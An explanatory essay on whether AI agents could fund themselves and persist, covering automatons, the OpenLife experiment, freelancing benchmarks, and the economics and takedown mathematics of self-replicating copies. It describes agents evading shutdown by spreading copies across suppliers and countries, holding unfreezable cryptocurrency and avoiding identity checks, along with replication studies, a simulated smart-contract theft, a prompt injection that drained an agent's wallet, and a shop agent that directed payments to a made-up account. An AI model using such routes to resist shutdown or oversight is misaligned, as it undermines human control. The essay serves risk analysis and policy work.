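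An automaton with enough money can copy itself. It rents a new virtual machine, funds the child's wallet and writes the child's instructions. The child then has to support itself, and it can exchange messages with its parent. An automaton can also edit its own code and install new tools while it runs. The software logs every change for the creator to inspect and limits how often the agent can make them.

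The agent cannot edit its constitution, a set of three laws that every child agent inherits. The first forbids harming people, even if the agent will run out of money as a result. The second requires it to earn its money through honest work that others choose to pay for, which rules out spam and scams. The third forbids deception but allows the agent to withhold its strategy and instructions from strangers. A person could change these laws before launching an agent, because the code is open.

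### Who runs the cloud?

Automatons run on Conway Cloud, which rents them virtual machines and sells them access to models, including closed ones from Anthropic and OpenAI. Conway Research requires only payment in stablecoin, not a human account. Wen bought physical servers to expand the service.

According to a post on the website of OKX, a cryptocurrency exchange, Conway's closed-source server handles the accounting and checks the payments. The credit balance that determines whether an automaton keeps running is therefore a company record, which outsiders cannot audit as they could a balance on a blockchain. Conway could also switch off the machines. Automatons depend on Conway for hosting, accounting and usually the model that makes their decisions, although the documentation describes them as sovereign.

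Creators can also keep their automatons running by using a command in the software to add money to an agent's balance. An automaton that has run for months may therefore have been funded by paying customers or only by its creator.

### Thousands of agents, but how much income?

Wen said in a February 2026 interview that thousands of automatons were already running, according to TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026). He based this on the programs that kept checking the project's code repository for updates. He also said that he was loading server credits $1,000 at a time, that agents used them up within minutes, and that he had reached the limit on his personal credit cards.

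Update checks suggest that copies of the software were running, and the drained credits suggest that the agents had a use for computing, but neither is evidence of income. If Wen was paying for the servers himself, the credits count against the claim that the agents covered their own costs.

Wen was vague about what the agents earned. He explained that an agent with a profitable strategy, for example on the betting market Polymarket, would keep it secret, as a human trader would. That is a good reason not to publish the strategy, but Conway could have published the agents' total income without revealing it. Wen expected most automatons to fail and a few to do very well, as with start-ups.

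As of October 2026, there appears to be no later public count of running automatons and no public measurement of their income. There are a few traces of individual agents, such as Tiphis's March 2026 post *Surviving as an AI Agent*. It is signed by an automaton called Fortune Cat, though a person could have written it. The post claims more than 230 hours of operation and a remaining balance of $7.61. The agent had started 371 short-lived worker agents, all of which had stopped running by then. The post recommends writing technical articles for tips as a working source of income, but it doesn't state how much the agent earned, and it ends by asking for tips.

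### OpenLife

*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-documented attempt to make agents earn their living. The team, which included some of the researchers who built the self-employed contract, ran six language-model agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks, until mid-June 2026. Each agent started with $600 and no assigned task, and was supposed to stop when the money ran out. Two used Claude Sonnet 4.6, two used Gemini 3.1 Pro, one used GPT-5.4, and one used Gemma 4, an open-weight model.

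People created accounts for the agents, repaired failures and made software changes that the agents requested. The researchers explain that much of this was necessary because websites are designed for human users and ask them to give a phone number or solve a puzzle meant to block software.

The agents had trouble with costs from the start. The software woke them every five minutes, at a cost of a few cents each time. One agent, which later named itself sami, spent most of its daily budget overnight on waking up and going back to sleep. The researchers lengthened the interval and later let the agents set it themselves.

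*I'm an AI Agent With a $600 Budget* (sami openlife, 2026) is an agent's own account of its first four days. The agent wrote four pieces of code for rewards worth $375 in total, but the page advertising them disappeared. It also made four bids on a marketplace for agents, and it ended the four days with no income.

The agents also lacked initiative at first, partly because their standard instructions included a rule against pursuing their own survival. In late April the researchers removed this rule and described the agents as artificial life. The agents then began many more activities without prompting, but they still didn't earn enough to cover their running costs. From 9 May the researchers kept them running with an allowance of $15 a day.

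Masumori and colleagues attribute the shortfall to agent software that was not yet good enough at sustained, self-directed work and to an internet that offered the agents almost no way to earn. They also observed that a model that can solve a problem someone gives it is much worse at finding problems whose solutions would help it survive. A self-funding agent needs this second skill because, unlike an employee, it has no manager to find useful work for it.

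The first income sami earned from work nobody had assigned came from a book. Around day 79, the agent collected its essays into *Living AI: 20 Essays* and put the book up for sale. A stranger bought it for $5 on day 85, and sami found out about a day later.

More sales followed, according to the agent's blog. *What It's Like When the Third One Sells* (samiopenlife, 2026) reports six sales worth $30 by 2 August, three of them to one person, who had bought a volume a month. Later in August, samiopenlife's *What It's Like When the Numbers Jump* reports ten sales worth $50. That total is uncertain because the post counts four new sales but describes two purchases of three volumes each, which would make six. Even $50 would cover only about three days of a $15 daily allowance.

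The essays may also have sold because a struggling AI wrote them. That is a legitimate way to earn money, but other agents would find it hard to copy, since readers are unlikely to want similar personal essays from thousands of them.

According to their paper, the researchers were still maintaining and subsidising all six agents in mid-June, and sami's $5 was the only income any agent had earned independently. A more flattering version of the story spread that summer. Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later* repeats a claim from X that the researchers walked away, five agents ran out of money, and sami survived by freelancing, though the article advises caution.

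### Good work and no buyers

A developer in Poland tried a similar experiment in August 2026. He gave an agent 21.50 USDC and a server, and his only instruction was to pay for itself. *Can an AI agent pay for itself?* is his application for money to continue the experiment, posted on Manifund, a website where donors fund projects. After a month the wallet held 22.61 USDC, so the agent had earned about $1.11. He put the server's cost at about $10 a day. On those figures, a month's costs were about 270 times the income, more than the 125 times he states.

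The agent's work was not obviously bad. It entered 50 competitions for bounties, which are rewards people post for completing a task. None of its entries was rejected, and it won first place twice, once against 128 people. The application does not explain why two wins brought in so little. All the agent's income came from bounties, and nobody bought any of the services it offered.

The developer then looked for buyers elsewhere. On 21 August he counted 15,155 listings in a registry of services that accept x402. Together they had taken in about $32,000 over 30 days, 68% of it through a single gift-card service. The median listing earned two cents a month. Another marketplace had 290 agents offering services but had never recorded a contract.

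This is only one agent, and its developer admits that a better one might have done well. He also wants funding to keep studying the question. But anyone can check the wallet's balance, and his count of the market is consistent with the low genuine sales that Ling and colleagues found on x402. These marketplaces attract sellers because an agent can list a service almost for free, but they do much less to attract paying customers.

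### Freelance projects

An agent might do better with ordinary clients, who already pay people for online work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on projects that freelancers had completed for pay, including architecture, animation, product design, audio and data analysis.

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* tests AI on 240 projects, 230 of which are private and count towards the scores. The average project cost the client $632.60 and took a professional 28.9 hours. The AI receives the client's brief and files, and human judges compare its work with the professional's. It succeeds if a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good.

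When the test appeared in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports much higher scores for models tested by July 2026, led by Claude Fable 5 at 15.8%. These models also had better supporting software, including a second agent that criticised the work before delivery.

The testers limited spending to $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5 because it charges more per token. With the average price, these limits give a rough idea of whether each model could have made money:

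| Model | Success rate | Expected income per project | Spending limit | Result if it spends the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $40 | $50 | −$10 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $53 | $50 | +$3 |
| Fable 5 | 15.8% | $100 | $150 | −$50 |

The most successful model loses the most in this calculation because its extra successes don't earn enough to cover its higher price. If it spent the full limit on every project, it would need to succeed on 24% of them to break even. The models probably spent less than the limit on many projects, which would improve all three results.

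Other assumptions overstate what the agents could earn. A few expensive projects greatly raise the average price, and the median is only $200. At that price, Opus 4.8 could expect about $17 per project and Fable 5 about $32. The table also assumes that a model is equally likely to succeed on cheap and expensive projects. The Center for AI Safety found some support for this, since success rates did not fall on projects that took people longer.

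More importantly, the test gives each model a project, whereas a freelancer has to find clients and persuade them. An agent with no reputation might make dozens of bids to win one job. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) adds that the tasks in such tests are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score would not mean that AI could do all the work of a profession. The index leaves out projects that require talking to the client, for example.

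### Knowing which jobs to take

An agent can also make money with a low average success rate if it chooses its jobs well. Early successes on the index came mostly in audio, image generation, report writing and data retrieval, according to Scale Labs. If an agent succeeded on 60% of small audio jobs and almost no architecture jobs, it could take only the audio jobs.

An agent could also check its own work and decline to deliver a bad result. This would protect its reputation but not recover the money already spent. However, AI is not yet good at this kind of checking. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it to match human verdicts on earlier models. The automated judge then approved 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges accepted 6.3%. Even if it had approved every project the human judges accepted, about two-thirds of its approvals would have been projects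 they rejected.

One of GPT-5.5's deliveries shows why checking is hard. A client had asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 built a crude 3D model and used an image generator to make a good-looking picture that was not rendered from it. Someone who looked only at the picture might have paid. To notice the problem, a judge had to open the 3D file in the right program and examine it, a kind of task that current agents do poorly.

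An agent that botched a job would lose the fee and could also lose later work, because clients leave reviews and platforms can close the accounts of sellers who attract complaints. A company can apologise and have an employee redo the work, but a fully independent agent would have to redo it with the same model that made the mistake.

### Running a shop

Running a shop tests more business skills than a freelance project does, because the manager has to decide what to sell, to whom and for how much. In Project Vend in 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had a version of Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. People did the physical work.

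The shop lost money. The agent ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and for a while told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. It also gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. In December 2025 Anthropic reported that newer models, better tools and stricter procedures had largely ended loss-making weeks. This suggests that many of the original mistakes were fixable, but people made the changes, and they also provided the premises and a building full of customers.

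Andon Labs also simulates the business in Vending-Bench, where a model starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for its vending machine. In the first results, from early 2025, the best model finished with more than four times its starting money on average. But every model had some runs in which it misread a delivery date, forgot an order or became fixated on an irrelevant problem, and it rarely recovered. A self-funding agent gets only one run, so it could go broke even if the average run is profitable. Much stronger models have appeared since, so these results are a better guide to what kind of failure to test for than to how often it happens now.

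### Takings and model costs in a simulated theft

An agent could steal money instead of looking for customers. In a simulation for a December 2025 Anthropic study, GPT-5 searched 2,849 recently published smart contracts for unknown flaws that would let someone take money from them. It found two, worth $3,694 in total, and the model calls cost $3,476.

That leaves $218, or about 6% of the takings, before any other costs. The result depends on only two successful thefts, so it could easily have been a loss, or a much larger gain if one of the contracts had held more money. If the same search had cost half as much, the margin would have been almost $2,000. Cheaper models therefore make theft profitable sooner too, at least until defenders use the same models to find the flaws first.

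### Cheaper models and cheaper work

The cost of a given level of ability has been falling fast. Qu and colleagues cite MiniMax M2.5, which its developer reported costs about a dollar an hour to run in some configurations. Fortune Cat used the same model and claimed to save around 90% by switching to smaller models. The most capable models can still be expensive, as Fable 5's larger budget shows, and an agent that reasons longer on each job can use enough extra tokens to cancel the savings from lower token prices.

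If pay and success rates stay the same, lower running costs raise a self-funding agent's profit. When the freelance agent succeeds on half of its $200 projects, cutting its cost per attempt from $50 to $5 raises its average profit per attempt from $50 to $95.

But every competitor can rent the same model at the same price. An agent that spends $5 per attempt and succeeds half the time needs only $10 per accepted project to cover its costs. Competitors can therefore keep undercutting one another until the price is close to $10. In general, competition pushes the price of a job towards

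cost per attempt ÷ success rate,

plus the cost of finding the client. Most of the benefit of cheaper models then goes to clients. Clients can also use the model themselves, which puts a further limit on what an agent can charge for passing on their request.

This takes time, and an agent that quickly adopts a better model may earn well until others catch up. It may also keep charging more if it has something competitors can't rent, such as a good reputation, regular customers or useful private data. Companies can get all of these more easily because they can sign contracts, meet clients and take responsibility when something goes wrong, and many clients will pay extra for that.

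However, an agent without an owner can stay in business even if competition leaves almost no profit, too little to interest a company, because like Hearn's taxi it has no shareholders to pay. Lower prices may also bring in customers who could never have afforded a human freelancer.

An agent that only breaks even on average is still at risk, because its income will vary from week to week and it has no average profit to rebuild its reserve after a run of bad luck. In the standard mathematical model, a gambler with limited money who plays a fair game indefinitely eventually loses it all. A larger reserve postpones the loss but doesn't prevent it. To have a chance of lasting indefinitely without gifts, an agent needs average revenue higher than its costs and a reserve large enough to cover any losses until profits build up.

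## Could anyone switch one off?

An agent can be profitable and still stop running because a supplier refuses to serve it. It needs a model, a machine and money it can spend, and customers have to be able to find it. For the report seller, a refusal would take effect at different speeds:

| Who refuses | What the agent loses | When it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Its means of making decisions | At the next model call, unless it has another model |
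| Host | The machine and anything stored only there | Immediately |
| Stablecoin issuer | The use of its savings | When it can't pay its next bill |
| Exchange | A way to swap cryptocurrency for ordinary money | Perhaps never, if its suppliers accept cryptocurrency |
| Domain registrar | Its web address | When it runs out of money for lack of customers |
| Code repository | Updates, and a source of code for new copies | Not until it needs to reinstall |

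### Models and machines

A developer such as OpenAI can stop an agent that runs on one of its closed models, along with all the agent's copies, by turning off the model's server. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) give this as their reason for mainly testing open-weight models in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*.

Models also refuse some tasks because of how their developers trained them. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to copy a model onto other machines in a test network. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 attempts, and the open-weight Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused in 77 of 124. The instructions varied, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but Qwen's refusals show that an open-weight model can come with its developer's restrictions. However, the developer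 can't add new restrictions to copies people have already downloaded, and anyone who runs a copy can retrain it.

An agent that uses an open-weight model does not depend on the model's developer, but it depends more on a host. The most successful open-weight model in the tests by Air and colleagues ran on a data-centre graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, which is far more powerful hardware than the report seller's $12-a-month server. Less capable models, with 14 billion parameters, can run on personal computers, according to Pan and colleagues. An agent with a small budget will probably have to buy its model calls from a company, which can refuse to sell them.

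Qu and colleagues call an agent's host a choke point. A decentralised host, which is a network of machines with many independent owners, is less of a choke point. If one owner refuses to run the agent, other machines are still available, and an authority trying to shut the agent down may have to deal with owners in several countries. But each owner can still turn off their own machine, and the network may rely on a single marketplace or key service. Decentralised hosting also doesn't remove controls that the developer has built into the agent. Spore.fun ran on such a network, and its developers could still shut down any agent with a kill switch.

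### Freezing the money

The issuer of a stablecoin can make an agent's savings in that coin unusable without learning the agent's private key. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* explains that a stablecoin's smart contract can let the issuer put an address on a deny list and freeze or confiscate the tokens there. The agent can still produce a valid signature, but the contract rejects the payment. A trusted execution environment doesn't prevent this because it protects only the key.

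Circle and Tether freeze tokens when sanctions authorities ask, and would find it hard to refuse. Allen and colleagues note that dollar stablecoins depend on a national currency, that large banks hold the reserves behind them, and that the few big issuers are subject to regulation and government oversight. These issuers can freeze tokens much as a bank can freeze an account. The US government requires banks to identify their customers and use that knowledge to halt transactions with people it considers dangerous.

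To freeze an agent's money, the issuer has to know the agent's address. An agent that sells through an x402 server reveals its address to every buyer. But a freeze doesn't shut down the agent's server. If the report seller had just paid a month's rent, it could keep running and buy model calls with any new income that the freeze didn't cover. A freeze therefore does more damage to an agent that relies on savings, like most of those described so far, than to one with steady customers.

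An agent could hold ether or bitcoin, which no company can freeze in this way, but the price might fall just before a bill was due. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* adds that stablecoins remain popular for money laundering despite issuers' power to freeze them, which suggests that freezing catches only some of its intended targets. Qu and colleagues still favour the power to freeze or seize an agent's funds after it causes harm, because the agent may have no identifiable owner and a court needs something to act against.

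### Exchanges, names and code

Financial regulators have mostly concentrated on the points where people exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money. Allen and colleagues trace this to guidance that FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime office, issued in 2013. Under that guidance, companies that exchange virtual currency are regulated as money transmitters, but people who only use it are not. An agent that keeps its own key and both earns and spends cryptocurrency may never need an exchange.

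An agent's suppliers will probably switch it off. A hosting company that accepts bitcoin still has to pay for electricity and staff, usually in ordinary money. If exchanges refuse coins from a flagged address, as Coinbase already does for x402 payments, the company has a reason to refuse that customer too. These controls are uneven because some exchanges check their customers poorly or operate from countries with little regulation.

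Domain registrars and code repositories have less power over an agent that is already running, because losing their services would not switch off its machine or take its money. If a registrar cancelled the agent's web address, customers who relied on that address could no longer find the agent. If a repository removed the agent's code, the agent would get no more updates and would need another source of code to copy itself.

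### A race between copies and takedowns

An agent can survive the loss of one machine if it has copies on others. Qu and colleagues express the condition for lasting survival as a race:

start rate > takedown rate.

Suppose an agent has 10 copies, each of which starts new copies at an average rate of 0.12 a day. Opponents stop each copy at an average rate of 0.10 a day. A copy then lasts ten days on average and starts an average of 1.2 others in that time. The expected number of copies grows by about 2% a day and doubles to 20 in about 35 days.

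Growth on average doesn't guarantee survival, because an unlucky run of early takedowns could remove every copy. Mathematicians call this model a birth-and-death process, and it gives an exact chance of extinction. Let *q* be the probability that one copy and all its descendants eventually disappear. The next event for that copy is a takedown with probability 0.10 ÷ 0.22, or the start of a new copy with probability 0.12 ÷ 0.22. After a takedown, the line is extinct. After a new start there are two lines, and both have to die out, which has probability *q*². Therefore

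q = (0.10 ÷ 0.22) + (0.12 ÷ 0.22) × q².

The solutions are *q* = 1 and *q* = 0.10 ÷ 0.12, or about 83%. When the start rate is higher than the takedown rate, the smaller solution is the correct one. All ten original lines have to die out for the agent to disappear, so the chance of eventual extinction is

(0.10 ÷ 0.12)¹⁰ ≈ 16%.

The table keeps the start rate at 0.12 a day and changes the takedown rate.

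| Takedowns per copy per day | Extinction chance from 1 copy | Extinction chance from 10 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 0.10 | 83% | 16% |
| 0.11 | 92% | 42% |
| 0.12 or more | 100% | 100% |

Opponents can eliminate an agent without finding every copy at once. In this example, raising the takedown rate from 0.10 to 0.11 more than doubles the chance that the agent dies out. An agent is also much easier to eliminate early, when it has only one or two copies.

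The start rate depends partly on money. At a rate of 0.12 a day, each copy has to pay for a new one about every eight days. A copy that made a profit of $10 a day would have saved about $83 by then, but the agents described in the last section earned far less. If no copy can afford to start another, the start rate is zero, and the agent disappears once takedowns or unpaid bills have removed the copies it began with.

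### What the copies have in common

The 16% figure assumes that the takedown of one copy doesn't make the takedown of another more likely. This is a serious flaw, because copies of one agent normally share code, a model and a type of money, and may also share a host or a wallet. If all ten use the same closed model, its developer can stop them all at once.

Suppose there is a 2% chance each month that a shared supplier cuts off every copy. The chance that this doesn't happen within five years is 0.98⁶⁰, or about 30%, however many copies there are. If the monthly risk never falls, the supplier will almost certainly cut them off eventually.

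The agent can reduce this risk by using several suppliers. If five of the ten copies use one supplier and five use another, five will keep running if either supplier refuses service. At the original rates, those five have a 40% chance of later extinction, compared with 16% for all ten. But the suppliers have to be independent. Two companies that resell the same closed model both depend on its developer, and two hosts may rely on the same key service. Automatons, for example, all depend on Conway.

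Copies can also fail together without a supplier's involvement. Allen and colleagues warn that even different AI models tend to fail in similar ways, and cite research in which prompts that got past one model's safeguards also worked on others. The danger is greater for copies with the same model and instructions. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* describes an attacker who injected a command into AIxbt, a popular agent, and got it to send about $100,000 worth of its ether. A similar attack could empty the wallets of many identical copies in turn.

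Opponents can also lower the start rate. Qu and colleagues suggest that authorities and suppliers watch for unusual patterns of automated server rental, add costs for fully automated customers and, in sensitive settings, require proof that a human is present. In the ten-copy example, cutting the start rate from 0.12 to 0.09 a day would make extinction certain even with no extra takedowns. It therefore matters how well current models can start copies of themselves and what hinders them.

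### How well can models copy themselves?

AI systems have already copied themselves in tests. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024) reported tests of whether two open-weight models could copy themselves on a local system. In the larger 2025 study, Pan and colleagues gave 32 AI systems ten attempts each, and 11 succeeded. The success rate rose from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters to 70% for one with 123 billion.

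A successful copy in that study had to run separately from the original and do everything the original could, but it ran on a machine the agent already had access to. A self-funding agent also has to find a machine, satisfy the company that rents it out, and pay. The study is strong evidence that models can do the copying, but little evidence about whether they can do these other steps.

RepliBench, a set of tests from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers more of these steps separately. Air and colleagues report that on 15 of RepliBench's 20 groups of tasks, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. According to Allen and colleagues, the models could handle many component tasks, such as renting servers from cloud providers, but could not complete the whole process and had particular trouble with identity checks.

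Models have improved since then. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says success rates on component tasks rose from under 5% to over 60%, though only in controlled, simplified environments. Identity checks may also be becoming less of an obstacle. BABL AI's *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards* reports that AISI saw models increasingly succeed at passing them, also in controlled conditions.

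An agent that succeeds at 60% of separate tasks can still be unlikely to complete a series of them. If copying required five steps, each with a 60% chance of success, the agent would complete all five only about 8% of the time without retries. It would do much better if it could safely retry each step, but a failed identity check might get its account closed.

An agent can also avoid identity checks by using suppliers that don't require them, though this leaves it fewer companies to choose from. Alby's parent agent, for example, rented its child's server without an identity check.

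In the newest results, models take over machines instead of renting them. In May 2026, Air and colleagues reported that open-weight models had copied themselves onto deliberately vulnerable test machines, and that the best model succeeded 33% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 had a success rate of 81%, the study's most quoted figure, but it was installing a different, open-weight model because it has no access to its own parameters.

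Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, compared the test environments to "soft jelly". He expected the results to look much less alarming in a real company with even moderate monitoring, since making each copy would mean sending around 100 gigabytes across the network. The researchers themselves call their simulation of unchecked spread an upper limit, according to The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*, because a real agent would have to find vulnerable machines with powerful enough graphics processors and most attempts would fail against stronger defences.

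This evidence is more relevant to an unstoppable agent than to a self-funding one. A self-funding agent can rent computing power without breaking into any machines, and an agent that steals it doesn't have to earn enough to cover its costs. Stealing also gives the machines' owners a strong reason to remove the program, so it may raise the takedown rate as well as the start rate.

Smaller models would be easier to move and could run on more machines. In October 2026 Anthropic warned that small models might be able to copy themselves onto cheap internet-connected devices within months. The Express Tribune's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that models with under 30 billion parameters struggled to complete the whole process. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) lists objections that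 the experiments were simplified and that the controlling model ran on another machine. If so, switching off that machine could have stopped the whole system, so the experiments did not show that the system could run independently of a host.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) rates the evidence for autonomous replication as "Speculative" because the two studies it assessed point in opposite directions. The rating describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability that models can replicate autonomously. The review covers only systems available up to mid-2025, so it excludes the newer models that Air and colleagues tested.

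*Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting AI systems that have escaped control, states that current agents cannot yet replicate fully autonomously with publicly available techniques. It bases this on AISI's work from 2025. The tests by Air and colleagues do not overturn that judgement for real conditions, because the researchers provided the targets and made them easy to enter. None of these studies shows an agent earning money, renting machines under ordinary commercial conditions and replacing lost copies for months, as an autonomous AI DAO would have to do to survive repeated takedowns.

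### Would control over suppliers be enough?

Haseeb Qureshi, a cryptocurrency investor, argued in 2026 that the infrastructure for unstoppable agents exists or is close. Allen and colleagues write that the necessary capabilities are already emerging and improving rapidly. Qu and colleagues argue that the technical parts already exist and that a developer would mainly have to combine them. They accept that nobody has yet produced a fully self-sovereign agent, partly because it is hard for an agent to earn enough.

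The opposing view is that companies and governments control enough suppliers to keep such agents from lasting. The projects built so far support this view considerably. The makers of Spore.fun and tee_hee_he could stop their agents at any time, and Conway can turn off the servers that automatons rent. But none of these projects was a determined attempt to resist shutdown, so they don't show how one would turn out.

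Qu and colleagues reply that central control "affects prevalence, not existence". An agent can spread its copies across several providers and countries, and having its own wallet makes it less dependent on any one sponsor. They also doubt that legal penalties would deter every developer, since some would release an agent as an experiment, for ideological reasons or to do harm.

The reply does answer the claim that control makes such agents impossible. One permissive host and one usable open-weight model may be enough to keep a single copy running. But prevalence affects existence, because rare agents are more likely to disappear. In the earlier example, an agent with ten copies has a 16% chance of dying out. If stricter suppliers reduce it to three copies, the chance rises to 58%. If they also push the start rate below the takedown rate, the agent is certain to die out.

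An agent limited to a few willing suppliers would face other problems. Those suppliers could charge more, an anonymous host might steal from its wallet, and customers might avoid it if exchanges had flagged its payments. Each of these would make it harder for the agent to break even, which it must do to pay for replacements. Its copies would also be more likely to share a supplier, and therefore to stop at the same time.

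Some of these agents could still exist if people kept launching them. A developer who releases a new agent whenever the last one disappears creates another chance for one to spread. Control over suppliers can make each attempt short and expensive, but it can't guarantee that every attempt will fail.

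## Would it grow by reinvesting?

An agent that covers its costs and keeps a reserve can run for years without growing. To grow, it also needs money left over to pay for copies of itself, and enough customers to keep them busy.

An agent that costs $10 a day to run and earns $11 saves $1 a day. If starting a copy costs $50, the agent can fund one after 50 days. The two agents then save $1 a day each, so there are four by day 100 and 64 by day 300.

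A copy also has to last long enough to pay for its successor, which takes 50 days in this example. If takedowns come at random, some copies will stop before then and the others have to make up for them, so copies must last about 72 days on average to keep their number steady. The copies in the earlier takedown example lasted ten days on average. At a profit of a dollar a day, fewer than one in a hundred of them would have run long enough to fund a replacement.

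### When the copies share a market

Suppose every copy sells the same service, and customers spend a total of $1,000 a day on it. Up to 90 copies can earn $11 a day each. Any more than that have to split the same $1,000. At 100 copies, each earns $10, which only covers its costs, so growth stops.

The last few copies take a long time to fund. With 95 copies, each makes about 53 cents a day in profit and needs 95 days to save $50. With 99, each makes 10 cents a day and needs more than 16 months.

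Copies that don't coordinate can also outgrow their market. The 64 copies that exist on day 300 will each have saved $50 by day 350. If each spends it on a new copy that day, 128 copies will share the market, and each will earn $7.81 a day, $2.19 less than it costs to run. Copies will then fail, starting with those that have the smallest reserves, until about 100 remain.

A single owner would stop at about 90 copies, which together make $90 a day, because ten more would only take customers from the rest and reduce the total to nothing. But a copy that keeps its own money can still gain by starting one of those ten, since other copies lose most of those sales.

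### What would move the ceiling?

The largest number of copies that a market can support is

customers' daily spending ÷ daily cost per copy.

Cheaper computing raises this number. If each copy cost $5 a day to run, the same $1,000 a day would support 200 copies. But if competition then halved the price and customers bought no more than before, they would spend only $500 a day, which would again support only 100 copies.

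Better models could help more by letting the agent sell work it couldn't do before. A second market worth $3,000 a day would support another 300 copies at $10 a day each. Qu and colleagues expect opportunities for profit to decay as platforms change their rules and defences improve, so an agent would have to keep finding new ones. They warn that an agent that revises its own methods can get worse at things it used to do well, and that reliable self-modification is still an unsolved problem.

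Qu and colleagues reply to sceptics that an agent doesn't have to be profitable at everything, or all the time, to support itself. Doing well in one narrow field may be enough. This is a good argument that agents could survive, but it gives less reason to expect them to grow, because a narrow field usually has few customers.

Competition from companies that run the same models would reduce the number of self-funding copies the market could support. If these companies won $600 of the $1,000 because clients wanted a contract and a supplier with a bank account, the remaining $400 would support 40 copies. Companies can also expand faster by borrowing. The agent in the example takes almost a year to fill its market from savings, whereas a company with a $5,000 loan could start 100 copies on the first day.

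Qu and colleagues suggest that self-sovereign agents could come to dominate some markets for digital work, because they run continuously and cost little to copy. Agents owned by a company have the same advantages, so this is a reason to expect AI to displace freelancers, but not to expect AI without an owner to displace AI that has one.

Ling and colleagues' range for genuine x402 trade on Base comes to between $670 and $72,500 a day. If $10-a-day agents won all of those sales, the market would support roughly 67 to 7,250 of them.

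### Who keeps the profit?

Growth also depends on how much of the profit the developer takes. Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements. With independent wallets, each copy keeps everything it earns. With a shared wallet, all copies pay into and draw from one balance that the developer set up. With dual wallets, each copy has a private wallet and pays part of its surplus into a second wallet shared with the developer, as a kind of tax.

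The table applies these to the agent that saves a dollar a day, before it reaches the market's limit. In the taxed version, each copy keeps its first $20 of savings and hands over half of the rest.

| Arrangement | Copies after 200 days, with the original | What the developer gets by then |
|---|---|---|
| Independent wallets | 16 | Nothing |
| Shared wallet | 31, if the developer takes nothing out | Control of the whole balance |
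| Taxed wallets | 4 | About $130 |

The shared wallet produces the fastest growth because no money sits idle. If ten independent copies had $30 each, none could afford a child, whereas a shared wallet with the same $300 would pay for six. But a thief who obtained the key, or a developer who withdrew the money, could stop every copy from expanding.

Tax slows growth because each copy needs 80 days instead of 50 to save $50. The threshold matters as much as the rate, because if it were above $50, a copy could spend its savings on a child before it owed any tax. Early taxation also costs the developer money in the long run. By day 200, the 31 copies with a shared wallet make $31 a day in total, so they can earn the taxed version's entire $130 in less than five days.

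Qu and colleagues expect developers to try shared and taxed wallets first because those wallets bring the developers income. Independent wallets protect the copies best from interference, but a developer who chooses them must want something other than income, such as the result of an experiment.

### Thousands or millions of copies?

In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, considered what a system might accomplish with years of running time and "thousands or millions of copies". A system capable of what the paper calls "autonomous replication and adaptation" can, among other things, make money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime, and use it to obtain more computing power.

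The definition doesn't require a system to steal its own parameters or escape from its developer. METR wanted a threshold that would still be useful if someone had leaked or stolen the parameters, since the system might then already have access to them. In 2024, METR returned to the subject with a threat model it called rogue replication.

At the $10 a day per copy assumed here, a thousand copies would need to earn $3.65 million a year, and a million copies $3.65 billion. Crime could raise the limit on growth because a thief doesn't need willing customers, but it would also lead to more takedowns.

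*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review that draws on METR's work, judges whether a model could replicate autonomously by the length of software task it can complete half the time. It puts the threshold at tasks lasting weeks and GPT-5 at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gave a figure of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but cautioned that its tests could not reliably measure anything longer. If "weeks" means two working weeks, or 80 hours, GPT-5 fell short by a factor of 35 and Mythos Preview by a factor of five at most.

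That is fast progress towards the threshold. But the tests measure software skill, and an agent that passed the threshold would still have to earn enough to pay for its copies. The review also warns that replication could lead to systems optimised to survive and spread rather than to serve human values. This could happen without anyone intending it.

### What happens when copies differ

Suppose one type of agent earns $11 a day and another earns $12, and each passes its method on to its copies. The first can fund a copy every 50 days and the second every 25. If we start with one of each, after 150 days there will be eight of the first type and 64 of the second.

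Competition then widens the difference. If a crowded market cuts every copy's income by $1.50 a day, the first type loses 50 cents a day and eventually shuts down, while the second still makes 50 cents a day.

This is natural selection, which requires copies to vary, offspring to inherit the differences, and the differences to affect how many offspring a copy leaves. It can happen without any agent wanting to survive or any person choosing which agents do.

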